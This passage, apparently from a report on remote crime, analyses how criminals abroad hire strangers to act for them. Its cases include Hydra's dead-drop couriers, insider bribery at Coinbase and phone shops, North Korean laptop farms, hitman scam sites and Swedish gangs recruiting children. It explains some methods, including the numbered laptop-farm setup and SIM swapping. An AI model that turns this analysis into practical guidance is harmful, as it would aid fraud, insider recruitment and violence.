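The Russian-language drug trade went further and had strangers deliver almost every purchase. Its main market was Hydra, a dark web site that people reached through anonymising software. Hydra opened in 2015, and German police closed it in April 2022. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office estimated its 2020 sales at €1.23 billion or more and counted over 19,000 seller accounts and about 17 million customer accounts.

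Hydra certainly had fewer buyers than accounts. In 2019 the Russian investigative outlet Proekt reported that only 393,000 of Hydra's 2.5 million accounts at the time, or 16 percent, had ever bought anything. The same share of 17 million accounts would be about 2.7 million buyers.

On most dark-web markets, sellers send drugs by post. Sellers on Hydra instead had couriers hide small packages around a city before anyone had ordered them. A buyer paid in cryptocurrency, received a location and a photograph, and went to find the package. The seller, the courier and the buyer never had to meet, and the seller could be in another country.

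Hydra discouraged sellers from cheating partly by holding their money. The security firm Flashpoint and the analytics firm Chainalysis reported in 2021 that sellers had to complete at least 50 sales before they could withdraw their earnings, and keep a balance worth $10,000 in their accounts. Buyers rated sellers out of five stars, and Hydra's staff ruled on disputes. A seller who disappeared with customers' money would lose the balance and a reputation that had taken months to build.

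Sellers used similar methods on their couriers. A new courier usually had to leave a deposit or hand over a copy of an identity document, much like the American reshipping mules. The courier then photographed every hiding place. The photographs rarely let a seller settle any one complaint, because the courier could have come back for the package, a passer-by could have found it, or the buyer could have found it and denied it. But each courier hid many packages, and one with a much higher complaint rate than the others was probably stealing or careless. The seller could then fine the courier, keep the deposit or stop sending work.

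The deposit and the ratings were not always enough, even in the trade that relied on them most, and some sellers also used violence. Researchers at the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime have described enforcers known as *sportiki*, or "sportsmen", who beat couriers accused of theft and film it as a warning to others. A seller can order a beating by message, but someone has to find the courier and carry it out.

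Couriers also took most of the legal risk. Under Russian law, selling drugs over the internet carries five to twelve years in prison, or ten to twenty when the quantity is large. Courts have imprisoned thousands of couriers, many of them young. The trade survived these arrests because new couriers need little training and a seller loses only the packages the arrested courier was holding.

Sellers could not break up every part of the business in this way. Someone has to make the drugs, which takes skill, equipment and a place to work undisturbed. Someone also has to hold the stock before couriers divide it. A person storing several kilograms can earn more by stealing them than from months of work, and a deposit large enough to prevent this would put off most applicants. Sellers sometimes passed even bulk stock through hidden caches to avoid meeting, but they still had to rely on whoever collected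 it.

### What closing Hydra changed

Hydra depended on servers in Germany, which German police seized on 5 April 2022 along with bitcoin worth about €23 million. The United States charged a Russian, Dmitry Pavlov, with administering the servers. In December 2024 a court in the Moscow region found that Stanislav Moiseyev had organised Hydra and sentenced him to life in prison. It sentenced 15 others to between 8 and 23 years.

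According to Chainalysis, the average daily revenue of all dark-web markets fell from $4.2 million just before Hydra's closure to $447,000 just after it. Their revenue for 2022 was about $1.5 billion, half the 2021 total. The US Department of Justice had estimated that Hydra accounted for 80 percent of the cryptocurrency passing through such markets in 2021.

Several Russian-language markets then competed for Hydra's trade, including OMG!OMG!, Mega, Blacksprut and Kraken. In January 2023 Kraken hacked another rival, Solaris, and took it over. Chainalysis estimated that all dark-web markets together took in about $2 billion in 2024, well above their 2022 total but below their total in Hydra's last full year.

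When the market closed, sellers lost their ratings and any money left in their accounts. They kept their couriers, who worked for individual sellers and could hide packages for the same seller on another site. This is probably why the trade recovered even though its best-known market did not. Buyers also already knew how to collect a hidden package, so they had little to learn when they switched to a new market.

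### Why distance mattered so little

Handling parcels and hidden drug packages suits a remote principal for three reasons. Each job is small, so a theft by one proxy loses the principal little. The jobs are nearly identical, so the principal can write the instructions once and compare each person's results with everyone else's. And the stuffer waiting for a parcel or the buyer looking for a package soon finds out whether the job was done. The principal can therefore tolerate a good deal of theft and incompetence, and doesn't have to judge anyone's character beforehand.

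A truckload of tequila lacks the first of these features. It is worth hundreds of times as much as the average reshipped parcel, and a driver who knew it was stolen could sell it or demand a larger share. The thieves avoided this problem by hiring a driver who did not know. They could also expect the driver to do the job, because truckers deliver valuable loads every day to get more work. This approach only helps when the task looks like an ordinary job, since a trucker will take tequila to a different address but will probably ask questions if told to sell it from the truck.

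Storage and sale were harder to hand to strangers in all three trades. Goods pile up in a warehouse, so one dishonest keeper can steal a lot of them, and one police search can recover them. Someone also has to find buyers for stolen freight and bargain with them. The New York case suggests that some thieves prefer to use their own people for collection too. Hackers had already won the hauling jobs, and the crew could have hired honest drivers, but it allegedly leased trucks and collected $3.3 million of cigarettes itself.

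## How do hackers get people inside companies and equipment inside countries?

Hackers can break into many companies from abroad without anyone's help. They need a person when access depends on something they can't copy over the internet. A badge opens a door only for someone standing in front of it. A company login often also requires the employee to respond to a prompt on their own phone. Staff in a phone shop can use its terminal to move a customer's number to another handset. An employer that hires only in the United States expects a new employee's laptop to connect from an American home.

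Hackers can offer to pay someone who already has the access or equipment they need, but often few people have it. Almost anyone with a bank account can become a money mule, while perhaps a few dozen people can let a stranger into a particular company. Each of them would risk their job by accepting, and could report the offer to their employer.

### Offers to employees

Ransomware crews lock a company's files, or steal them and threaten to publish them, until the company pays. Some have advertised openly for insiders. In 2021 LockBit, then one of the largest crews, changed the desktop background on computers it had locked to a notice promising millions of dollars for access to other companies. Outside technicians who come to repair the damage also see the notice, and they often have access to other firms' networks. It isn't clear whether anyone useful replied. Lapsus$, an extortion group made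 up largely of teenagers, advertised on Telegram in March 2022 for staff at phone companies, software firms and call centres. Microsoft, one of its victims, reported the same month that the group had got into some organisations by paying employees.

Other crews write to one person at a time. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, describes an offer he received in July 2025. Someone calling themselves Syndicate messaged him on Signal on behalf of a ransomware group called Medusa, offering him 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his computer. Syndicate soon raised the offer to 25 percent of a ransom they thought could reach tens of millions.

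Tidy asked how he could know that he would be paid, and Syndicate proposed a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000. Sellers on guarantee markets use deposits for the same purpose. But Tidy's quarter of a $20 million ransom would have been $5 million, so he would have had to trust Syndicate for about 99 percent of his fee.

Syndicate made the approach entirely remotely and seemed to know little about Tidy. He had no high-level access to BBC systems, and he was never sure that Syndicate knew he was a journalist. After three days of talking, he stalled, and the hackers lost patience and flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one by mistake. The BBC cut him off from all its systems as a precaution. Syndicate apologised, repeated the offer, and deleted the account a few days later.

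A well-known attempt to recruit a Tesla employee in Nevada was not remote. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, had met the employee years earlier and wrote to him on WhatsApp in July 2020, according to Fortune (2020). Two weeks later he travelled to the United States, where he made repeated trips to Nevada to persuade the man to install malware. The Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* gives the promised fee as $1 million, while SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* gives it as $500,000. The higher figure is a quarter of the $4 million the conspirators hoped to extort from Tesla, the same share that Medusa offered Tidy.

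The employee told Tesla, and Tesla called the FBI, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Kriuchkov had gone in person and spent days with the employee, but that did not help. He spent months in jail before a judge sentenced him to time served and deportation. Syndicate also failed, but lost only a Signal account.

Criminals obtained customer data from Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, by bribing workers. Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) reports that they offered cash to customer support agents outside the United States to copy names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and talk customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which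 refused and offered the same sum as a bounty on them.

Coinbase expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairs and reimbursements, although the theft potentially affected only about 1 percent of its monthly users, according to The Block's *Coinbase estimates $180M to $400M in costs tied to customer data breach* (2025). The criminals' profit was probably far lower than that. The agents had no passwords or private keys to sell, and Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025) reports that none leaked. The criminals therefore still had to deceive customers one by one.

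Customers who sued over the theft allege that an agent at an outsourcing firm in India photographed records and recruited colleagues. If so, the bribers needed to recruit only one stranger themselves, much as Earl's recruits found others before the Leyton fire. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive said that a former agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

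A single login can be worth much more than a set of customer records. Shortly before Syndicate's first message, police in Brazil arrested an IT worker for selling his login details to hackers. Police put the victim's loss at $100 million, while the man reportedly received under $3,000. He reportedly told police that someone first approached him outside a bar, so this sale may not have been fully remote either.

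Some insiders are already in touch with the criminals as part of their job, so the criminals don't need to search for them. Readers of Schneier on Security (2026) discussed a ransomware negotiator named Martino, whom victims brought in and trusted to bargain with their attackers. According to one reader, Martino used his knowledge of victims' insurance limits and negotiating strategies to help the attackers win larger payments.

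### The phone shop counter

A phone number works on whichever SIM card the phone company has linked to it. Shop staff can link a number to a new card, as they must when a customer loses a phone. In a *SIM swap*, a criminal gets someone to do this without the customer's consent. The victim's phone loses service, and their calls and texts go to the criminal's phone, including the codes that banks, email providers and cryptocurrency exchanges send to confirm a login or reset a password.

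The simplest method is to pay an employee. Jonathan Katz, who managed a phone shop in New Jersey, pleaded guilty in 2024 after SIM-swapping five customers' numbers for $1,000 in bitcoin per number and a share of the profits. Krebs reported that a leading member of Lapsus$ had offered employees of American phone companies up to $20,000 a week.

Some groups instead send someone into a shop to grab a tablet that an employee has already logged in to. An accomplice then uses it to swap numbers until the phone company blocks it. Others send someone to pose as a customer. In 2024, US prosecutors alleged that a woman took a fake identity document into an AT&T shop in Texas, and that her associates then stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency from a company. The case is closer to level 2 than level 1 because she allegedly belonged to the group.

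Bribing an employee suits a remote criminal better than either of these, because nobody has to travel. The employee already works at the counter, and the criminal knows within minutes whether the swap has worked. A robbery requires someone willing to run into a shop for a share of the proceeds from another person's theft.

### Threats at the victim's door

Ransomware crews also try to frighten victims who are reluctant to pay. In 2026 the security firm Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers had threatened employees' families or friends at 37 percent of the organisations. At 23 percent, someone had made a false emergency call to send police to a person's location (*swatting*). In an earlier survey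 of nearly 1,500 organisations, Semperis (2025) found that attackers threatened to physically harm executives in 40 percent of attacks.

Most of these tactics need no hired person. A crew can send a text from anywhere or mail a letter. In a swatting, police officers act as unwitting, unpaid proxies. The exception is physical intrusion, which 19 percent of victims reported, according to Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*.

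About 228 organisations in one survey would have had an intrusion at a home or office. In Australia, 41 percent of attacks involved intimidation or physical threats, and apparently 47 percent of those involved such an intrusion. That is 19 percent of all attacks, the same share as in the survey. *Ransomware gangs threaten Australian executives & families* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that attackers followed through at 53 percent of the Australian organisations that reported threats.

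These figures are hard to believe as they stand. Hundreds of intrusions should have led to many arrests, but well-documented cases of a ransomware crew sending someone to a victim's premises are rare. Respondents may not know who broke in, or whether the break-in was connected to the ransom. Semperis also sells protection against such attacks. The survey is decent evidence that threats are common, but it does little to show that crews can reliably send someone to carry them out.

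### How a laptop farm works

North Korea has thousands of state-controlled IT workers, many of them in China or Russia, who take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that the schemes earn $800 million a year. The North Korean government takes 85 to 90 percent of what the workers earn, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

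The workers can do the job from anywhere, but they have to seem to be in the United States. For this they pay Americans to run *laptop farms*, homes where employers' computers stay plugged in and online. Court records describe the same basic steps in case after case:

1. A worker abroad gets a remote job in the name of a real American, whose identity the worker has stolen or bought.
2. The employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. The address is the host's.
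3. The host sets up remote access and keeps the machine running. Fortune describes hosts who turn the laptops on each morning.
4. The worker uses the laptop from abroad, and the employer sees a connection from an American home.
5. The employer pays the salary into an American account, and the host or another accomplice sends most of it overseas.

Christina Chapman ran the best-known laptop farm from her home in Arizona. According to her indictment, a stranger messaged her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of their company, which makes this a level 1 recruitment. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* reports that she helped North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 companies, including a major television network and a car maker. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million, Tsui reports for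 CNN. Particle.news' *Arizona Woman Sentenced to 8.5 Years for Helping North Korean IT Workers* reports that between October 2020 and October 2023 she hosted more than 90 laptops and shipped 49 devices overseas. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025). That is about 1 percent of what the scheme earned, and less than $2,000 for each laptop she hosted. The money mule in Florêncio and Herley's example kept 10 percent, and the operators of reshipping sites took up to half the value of the goods. A laptop host can accept a much smaller share because the salaries continue for months and one person can look after dozens of laptops.

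Both sides also have a reason to keep their side of the deal. The worker notices at once if a laptop goes offline, and a host who wants next month's fee will turn it back on. A worker who cheats a host may lose a job that pays six figures, whereas reshipping sites could cheat their mules with little loss to themselves.

In another case, hosts cost more and the principals met one of them in person. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both of New Jersey, helped workers get jobs at more than 100 companies and earn over $5 million. They and four other hosts received nearly $700,000, or about 14 percent of those earnings. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* records that Kejia Wang went to China twice in 2023 to meet people behind the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was from North Korea. He then supervised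 at least five hosts in the United States. This is level 2, with Kejia Wang as the trusted local. In April 2026 the department announced sentences of 108 months for him and 92 months for Zhenxing Wang.

In early 2024, someone overseas also used one of the Wang scheme's laptops to take export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor.

### From large farms to small ones

A single house search can shut down a laptop farm like Chapman's and end dozens of jobs. She had labelled each laptop with the company and identity it belonged to, which presumably made the investigation easier. The FBI says that North Korean workers have since switched to using more farms with fewer laptops in each.

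Seizures fit this account, with fewer devices found per location over time. In October 2024, agents investigating the Wang case found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices at eight locations, or about nine at each. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected farms, which turned up about 200 computers, or about seven per farm. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and took 187 devices, fewer than five per home. The counts are not quite comparable, and some of the suspected farms may have held nothing. But if the trend is real, the workers are gaining safety by spreading out their laptops, which requires them to recruit more hosts. Replacing one host of 90 laptops with hosts of five takes 18 people, any of whom might talk to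 the police.

They have also had to pay each person to do more. In June 2025, the risk intelligence firm Nisos received an application from a supposed AI architect in Florida, and concluded that an AI tool was feeding the candidate answers during interviews. When Nisos asked how an invented hurricane had affected the candidate's home, the candidate reported minor rain and wind. Nisos sent a laptop anyway. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the laptop's camera showed a closet stacked with machines, and that the network had about 40 devices, around 20 of them in use.

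The laptop host could give this applicant an American internet connection but could not help in the interview. According to the FBI, workers now also hire Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings, give fingerprints and take urine tests, and they look for people who are short of money. They have also hired people to intimidate companies and laptop hosts by turning up at the companies or at the hosts' homes.

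In October 2026 US prosecutors charged 14 people over a North Korean remote work scheme that allegedly placed workers at more than 70 companies and earned about $3 million. An Ohio man, Trey Nolte, allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online, recruited one of the American defendants and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names, though prosecutors have not charged him. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped the investigation, expected it to have only a limited effect, mostly in the area of the raids (Otto 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*).

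Laptop farms are the closest human precedent for a remote actor renting a lasting physical presence. This presence is limited, since for most of the day the host only has to leave a computer switched on, but it has continued for years despite many arrests.

### Who sells, and who reports the offer

In most of the successful cases, hackers bought access that the seller already used every day. Coinbase's agents copied records they were allowed to open, Katz swapped phone numbers at his own counter, and Chapman plugged in computers in her own house. Kriuchkov's request was not much harder, but he failed because the only employee he tried to recruit told the company.

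Tidy also told his employer, after first consulting an editor. In 2024, someone texted T-Mobile and Verizon employees offering $300 for each SIM swap, and several of them posted the messages online. Public cases somewhat overstate how often people report such offers, because offers that people ignore, or accept without being found out, stay hidden. Syndicate told Tidy he would be surprised how many employees said yes, and named two companies as examples, but a recruiter has reason to exaggerate. *When the Call Comes from Inside* (2025), by the security firm Rapid7, calls insider recruitment a rising threat but cannot establish how often it succeeds.

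Even a low rate of reporting would hurt a crew that wants to enter one particular company. If one employee in ten would report an offer, and each decides independently, a crew that approaches ten of them has only about a 35 percent chance that none will report it. One report can put the whole company on guard. People who hire laptop hosts risk much less from a refusal, because the host does not work for the company they want to deceive and usually has no idea which company that is.

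## Can violence be ordered online?

For more than a decade, people have tried to buy killings from strangers on the internet, and nearly all of them paid a fraudster who never hired anyone. But gang leaders living outside Sweden get teenagers there, whom they often have never met, to shoot people and bomb front doors. Both groups send messages and money and offer similar prices, so something else must explain why the attacks the gangs order are so often carried out.

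### Murder sites that killed nobody

The best-known murder-for-hire site, Besa Mafia, claimed to have the Albanian mafia behind it. It later used other names, including Camorra Hitman and the #1 Hitman Marketplace. Customers typically paid $5,000 to $20,000 in bitcoin and placed thousands of orders, according to VICE's *The alleged scammers behind the most notorious murder for hire site*. Chris Monteiro, a British researcher who hacked the site in 2016 and read its orders, told the true-crime outlet Oxygen that such sites are "all scams without exception".

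The operator makes more money, at less risk, by cheating customers than by arranging murders. If a customer sends $10,000, an operator who does nothing keeps all of it, while one who hires a killer has to pass on most of the money and risks a life sentence. Few customers want a second murder, so the operator loses little by cheating them, and a cheated customer can hardly go to the police. Launderers on guarantee markets have the same incentive to cheat, but the market holds a deposit from them and relies on repeat customers. A murder site is both merchant and market, so no third party can penalize it for cheating.

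Besa Mafia's operator worked hard to make the site seem genuine. Monteiro told the podcast Darknet Diaries that he had written a wiki article calling all hitman sites scams, and that someone in Romania edited it to make an exception for Besa Mafia. Some journalists also believed the site was real. When a hacker leaked its data in 2016, including 250 accounts and 38 orders for killings, SiliconANGLE's *Hacker leaks data from darknet hitman website* (2016) described the site as a real business with mafia connections.

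Besa Mafia's operator did get some people to burn cars, according to a Motherboard investigation that the military news site SOFREP republished. The fires were probably advertising. Besa Mafia invited would-be hitmen to register, so the operator had a list of people who had offered to commit crimes for a stranger. The arson would be level 1 on the scale of remoteness, and it suggests that a fraudster with no gang could get someone to burn a car.

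The buyers were real, and their orders gave police evidence of what they intended:

- Stephen Allwine, an IT technician in Minnesota, paid more than $6,000 to have his wife killed, according to The Hustle's *Inside the dark web’s online murder-for-hire scams*. When nobody came, he killed her himself, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.
- John Musbach, of New Jersey, was facing charges for trading explicit photos with a teenager. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), he asked Besa Mafia whether 14 was too young for a target and offered up to $20,000. He later received six and a half years.
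- A woman in Illinois paid another site $12,000 to kill the wife of a man with whom she was having an affair, and pleaded guilty to attempted murder, according to OCCRP's *Italian Police Arrest Man who Hired Hitman on the Dark Web*.
- An Italian suspect allegedly paid about €10,000 for the murder of his ex-girlfriend. Europol identified the firm that had sold him the bitcoin, as Dissent (2021), in *Dark web hitman identified through crypto-analysis*, reported.

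The sites keep reappearing because people still pay. Romanian police arrested five men over the Besa Mafia scheme, and in January 2026 they arrested two more over another site, Online Killers Marketplace. *Dark web arrests in Romania linked to portal which offered services* (2026), a notice from the British regional police unit ERSOU, calls that site bogus.

### The murder of Yevgenia Shishkina

At least one online order seems to have ended in a killing. In October 2018 a gunman shot Yevgenia Shishkina, a senior Russian police detective, outside her home near Moscow. Five months later investigators announced two arrests. The alleged gunman, Abdulaziz Abdulazizov, was a 19-year-old student from St Petersburg, and his alleged accomplice was a 17-year-old schoolboy. Meduza's *The men who killed a Russian police detective last year* (2019), which summarises BBC Russian Service reporting, puts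 the price at 1 million roubles, or about $15,000. The schoolboy reportedly kept 40 percent for finding the gunman, leaving Abdulazizov roughly $9,000.

The suspects told investigators that the order came from the owner of Los Zetas, a drug shop on Hydra. The BBC identified the owner as Yaroslav Sumbayev, a hacker whom Shishkina had been investigating for train and plane ticket fraud. He had fled Russia and was living in Georgia. Sumbayev denied any part in the murder. According to Meduza's *‘I'm making this bitch's life hell’* (2019), Georgia extradited him in October 2019 over the ticket fraud, and Russia had not yet charged him with organising the killing.

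If the allegations are right, the client directed a murder from another country, but it is less clear whether he hired a stranger. The BBC first reported that the schoolboy had asked for temporary work on a drug forum and that the client replied the following month, which would make this a level 1 operation. It later reported that the schoolboy was already one of the coordinators of Los Zetas. In that case, the client gave an extra job to someone on his staff, who would have had some reason to expect payment.

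The gunman also collected his pistol from a hidden cache, much as Hydra's customers collected their drugs. Somebody near Moscow had to put it there, and an ordinary customer of Besa Mafia had nobody to do this.

Even so, the attack nearly failed. Abdulazizov testified that Shishkina saw the weapon and knocked him off his feet, and that he fired from the ground. Police found him through records of the taxis he took to and from the scene. Sumbayev had told a friend in 2017 that he was "organizing a contract killing". If he meant Shishkina's, it took at least nine months. In the meantime someone burned her car, a simpler job that the BBC also connects with Sumbayev.

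There may be another exception. *The Operator of a Dark Web Assassination Site Was Arrested in Russia* (Toulas, 2021) reports that Russian police arrested Sergei Magdanov in 2021 over murders that customers had allegedly ordered through his dark-web site, and that they traced him after rivals had two drug dealers killed in the Vladimir region. If both cases hold up, Monteiro's "without exception" is slightly too strong. But both involve the Russian drug trade, where couriers and enforcers were already used to taking orders from people they knew only online.

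### Four roles in a hired attack

Besa Mafia had people who wanted a murder and people who said they would commit one, but its operator did not want to connect them. In violence-as-a-service, intermediaries make that connection for a fee. Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026) divides violence-as-a-service into four roles. In the Shishkina case, the client would be the instigator, the schoolboy the recruiter, whoever left the pistol the enabler, and Abdulazizov the perpetrator.

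Dividing the work protects the instigator, because the perpetrator may know only the recruiter. Just six of the first 193 people arrested through Europol's GRIMM taskforce were instigators, according to the technology site Fudzilla.

An attack is level 2 if a gang member hands over the gun, but a principal can sometimes hire enablers online too. Europol's 2025 threat assessment, quoted in Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*, found that criminals recruit some helpers in group chats for a single task, such as watching a target. This lets them prepare attacks faster but lowers the quality. The perpetrators increasingly "appear to have little knowledge of the intended victims" or of the surroundings, which makes them more likely to hurt someone else.

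### How Swedish gangs came to hire children

Sweden's trade in hired violence developed around gang leaders who had moved abroad. Rawa Majid, the leader of the Foxtrot network, left for Turkey in 2018 and kept running it from there. In September 2023 his feud with a former ally, Ismail Abdo, spread to their relatives, and someone shot Abdo's mother dead at her home in Uppsala. The next month the national police chief said Sweden had never had so much violence. He said police had prevented about 80 imminent murders or explosions since January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden's police chief says escalation in gang violence is 'extremely serious'* (2023).

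The leaders needed people in Sweden to take the risks, and gangs increasingly found them through messaging apps. They have offered children as young as 13 up to €20,000 for a shooting, bombing or arson attack, according to OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025). Many never meet the people directing them. Swedish law has made children attractive to gangs because courts cannot jail anyone under 15 and usually send those aged 15 to 17 to closed youth care, as Al Jazeera's *'Ready to murder?'* (2025) explains. The government has announced plans to lower the age of criminal responsibility to 13 for serious crimes, according to Guyana Inquirer.

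According to The European Conservative's *Shootings Are Down in Sweden*, police suspected 158 children under 15 of involvement in murder plots in the first eleven months of 2025, up from 109 in the same period of 2024 and 36 in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since police gained wider eavesdropping powers over the same years.

Shootings in Sweden fell sharply while the number of young suspects rose. Reuters' *Shootings in Sweden halved in 2025 as police tackle gang crime* (2025) gives 390 shootings in 2022 and 147 in 2025 up to December. The Swedish police's table *Skjutningar per polisregion tolv månader* lists 24 people killed and 41 injured by gunfire over the twelve months to June 2026. A later police table, which apparently runs to August, lists 33 injured.

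Most of the plots involving children probably fail. According to Internazionale's *Homicides in Sweden hit lowest level in over a decade in 2025* (2026), one mass shooting in February 2025, unrelated to gangs, killed ten people, nearly a quarter of the year's gun deaths. That leaves a little over 30 other gun deaths, or about one for every five children suspected of plotting murder. This ratio could understate how often the plots succeed, because several children may take part in one plot and some killers use other weapons. It could also overstate the children's success rate, because adults and older teenagers committed some of the fatal shootings.

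Bombings, by contrast, increased. Police counted 181 detonations in the first eleven months of 2025, up from 136 a year earlier, and a police representative attributed most of the increase to extortion and unpaid debts. Experts told Al Jazeera that throwing a grenade at a doorway is a cheap way to frighten someone and often carries a shorter sentence because the courts do not treat it as attempted murder. It is also easier to carry out, because the thrower only has to find an address rather than a particular person.

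Swedish police stop many bombings early. Polisen's *Sprängningar per polisregion tolv månader* lists 48 attempts and 230 cases of preparation in the year to March 2026. If detonations continued at their 2025 rate of about 200 a year, nearly six in ten of all recorded cases never led to an explosion. The true share of failures is presumably higher, because police don't learn of every plot that a teenager abandons.

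Attacks that succeed often harm the wrong people. Gang shootings in Sweden killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 in three years, including people the shooter mistook for someone else, according to Euronews' *More than 20 bystanders killed in Sweden gangland shootings in three years* (2026). The Swedish police's bomb data centre says in its report on 2025 (Nationellt bombdatacenter, 2026) that explosions commonly affect people with no part in the conflict. A gang that wants to frighten its debtors may tolerate such mistakes, but they matter much more to a principal who wants one particular person dead.

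Most of this violence is probably level 2, since a leader abroad can rely on members in Sweden for weapons and local knowledge. But the perpetrators can come from far away. By June 2025 Europol had linked at least 25 violent acts in Denmark to Swedish networks. ABC News' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests* reports that Swedish police arrested a minor in January 2026 over a shooting outside a Dutch prison. In Hamburg, a young Dutchman attacked a senior figure in Chechen organised crime over territory in the red-light district. GI-TOC's *Child soldiers of Europe* reports that he seemed to have no links to the city's underworld, and that someone had brought him in for the shooting. Police arrested both him and his victim. States have also hired from this market. Iran, for example, has used Swedish gangs.

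### Bricks, firebombs and shootings within the Com

The Com, short for "the Community", is a loose network of online groups whose members commit fraud, extort children and attack one another. Europol first identified it in 2021 and says most members are between 8 and 17 years old. Some older members are SIM swappers, who have stolen large amounts of cryptocurrency and made enemies of other thieves.

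In September 2022 Krebs described chat channels where such people paid strangers to attack their rivals' homes. The simplest job was a "bricking", or throwing a brick through a window. Others included slashing tyres and firebombing or shooting at a house. One customer asked for anyone who lived near Edmonton, in Canada.

Patrick McGovern-Allen, of New Jersey, took on some of the more serious jobs, helping to firebomb one house in Pennsylvania and shoot at another. In chat messages offering to do more, he mentioned what he had already done. Police arrested him in August 2022, when he was 21, and a judge later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison.

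These attacks were level 1. The buyers had no organisation in Pennsylvania and hired McGovern-Allen over the internet. They also had little need for an enabler, because bricks are easy to find and many Americans can get a gun without a gang's help. Videos of the attacks circulated online, which let the buyers check the work and humiliate their rivals.

A buyer from outside the Com might not do as well, because an unknown account has no status to offer. Europol reports that the Com's members often want notoriety or a sense of belonging, and that children may commit violence to gain entry to a group or because another member commissioned it. Someone already known in the network can offer status in place of some of the money, so the sums paid are a poor measure of what it takes to get the violence done.

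### Kidnappings for cryptocurrency in France

Kidnappers need far more from the people they hire. On 21 January 2025, a group seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and his partner at their home in central France. The kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a ransom, reportedly €10 million. Police freed both captives within about two days. The kidnappers received part of the ransom, but investigators had most of it frozen.

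In May, kidnappers in Paris took the father of a man who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. They cut off one of his fingers and reportedly demanded between €5 million and €7 million. Police freed him after about two days. Later that month, masked men tried to force the daughter of Pierre Noizat, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Paymium, into a van on a Paris street. Her husband fought back, passers-by came to help, and the attackers drove off without her.

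By the end of May, French prosecutors had placed 25 people, aged 16 to 23, under investigation over the attack on Noizat's family and other suspected plots. On 4 June, police in Tangier, Morocco, arrested Badiss Mohamed Amide Bajjou, a 24-year-old French-Moroccan whom investigators suspected of organising kidnappings from abroad.

An organiser in another country can easily collect a ransom, because a victim's family can send cryptocurrency anywhere, but holding a prisoner is harder to organise from abroad. A shooting takes seconds, while a kidnapping crew needs a vehicle, a hiding place and guards who will stay for days while hundreds of police officers look for them. Each extra person might also talk or leave. If someone abroad did direct these kidnappings, one of the crew probably had to take charge in France. The kidnappings would then be level 2 if the organiser already knew that person,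 and level 1 if the organiser had hired a stranger.

### What a gang has that an anonymous buyer lacks

Unlike the gangs, the customers of Besa Mafia had no way to find someone who would carry out an attack and to make sure that they did it. Money does not explain the difference in results. Musbach's offer of $20,000 was close to the most that OCCRP reports for a Swedish teenager, and more than Shishkina's alleged killers received between them.

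A gang's reputation attracts some of these people. Teenagers in Sweden have heard of Foxtrot, and a network that needs new recruits every month has a reason to pay at least some of them. An anonymous buyer who wants one killing has no such reason, and a recruit may well guess this. Reputation doesn't guarantee payment. Wagner apparently held back the full fee for the Leyton fire, but its recruits had believed they would be paid.

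The gangs also have weapons in the country where the attack is to take place. Al Jazeera traces the grenades used in Sweden to surplus stocks that smugglers brought from the Balkans after the wars of the 1990s. A principal abroad can build up such a supply. For *Breaking Klad*, a study of the Russian dark-web drug trade, Daly and Shortis (2024) interviewed a man in Geneva whose couriers hide weapons around Russia for customers to collect. He says he has 300 employees, so his case doesn't show that a lone buyer could do the same.

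The power to punish may be the hardest of the three to do without. Enforcers in the Russian drug trade can trace couriers through the identity documents the couriers handed over, and they have tortured people and killed at least one. Police in Belarus arrested 14 such enforcers, aged 17 to 25, in 2023. Daly and Shortis found nothing comparable on Western dark-web markets.

A remote principal can buy this kind of punishment cheaply. In the Russian city of Cheboksary, two young men working for a shop allegedly set fire to the apartment door of a courier suspected of theft, for 10,000 roubles (about $100). The shop presumably had other couriers to deter. A buyer who wants a single killing gains little from punishing a recruit who runs off with the advance, and would have to trust another stranger to do it. Even large shops cannot always make people afraid. A former shop operator, who worked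 entirely online, told Daly and Shortis he had skimmed money from bitcoin payments. He left unharmed after his employers accused him of it.

An outsider could try to get around all this by paying a criminal network that already has recruits, weapons and enforcers. Europol says some networks sell violence to other criminals, but those customers usually have contacts who can vouch for a seller. A newcomer would have to judge the offer from a website or a chat account, and thousands of people believed that Besa Mafia, a scam, was real.

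## What have states achieved with saboteurs hired by message?

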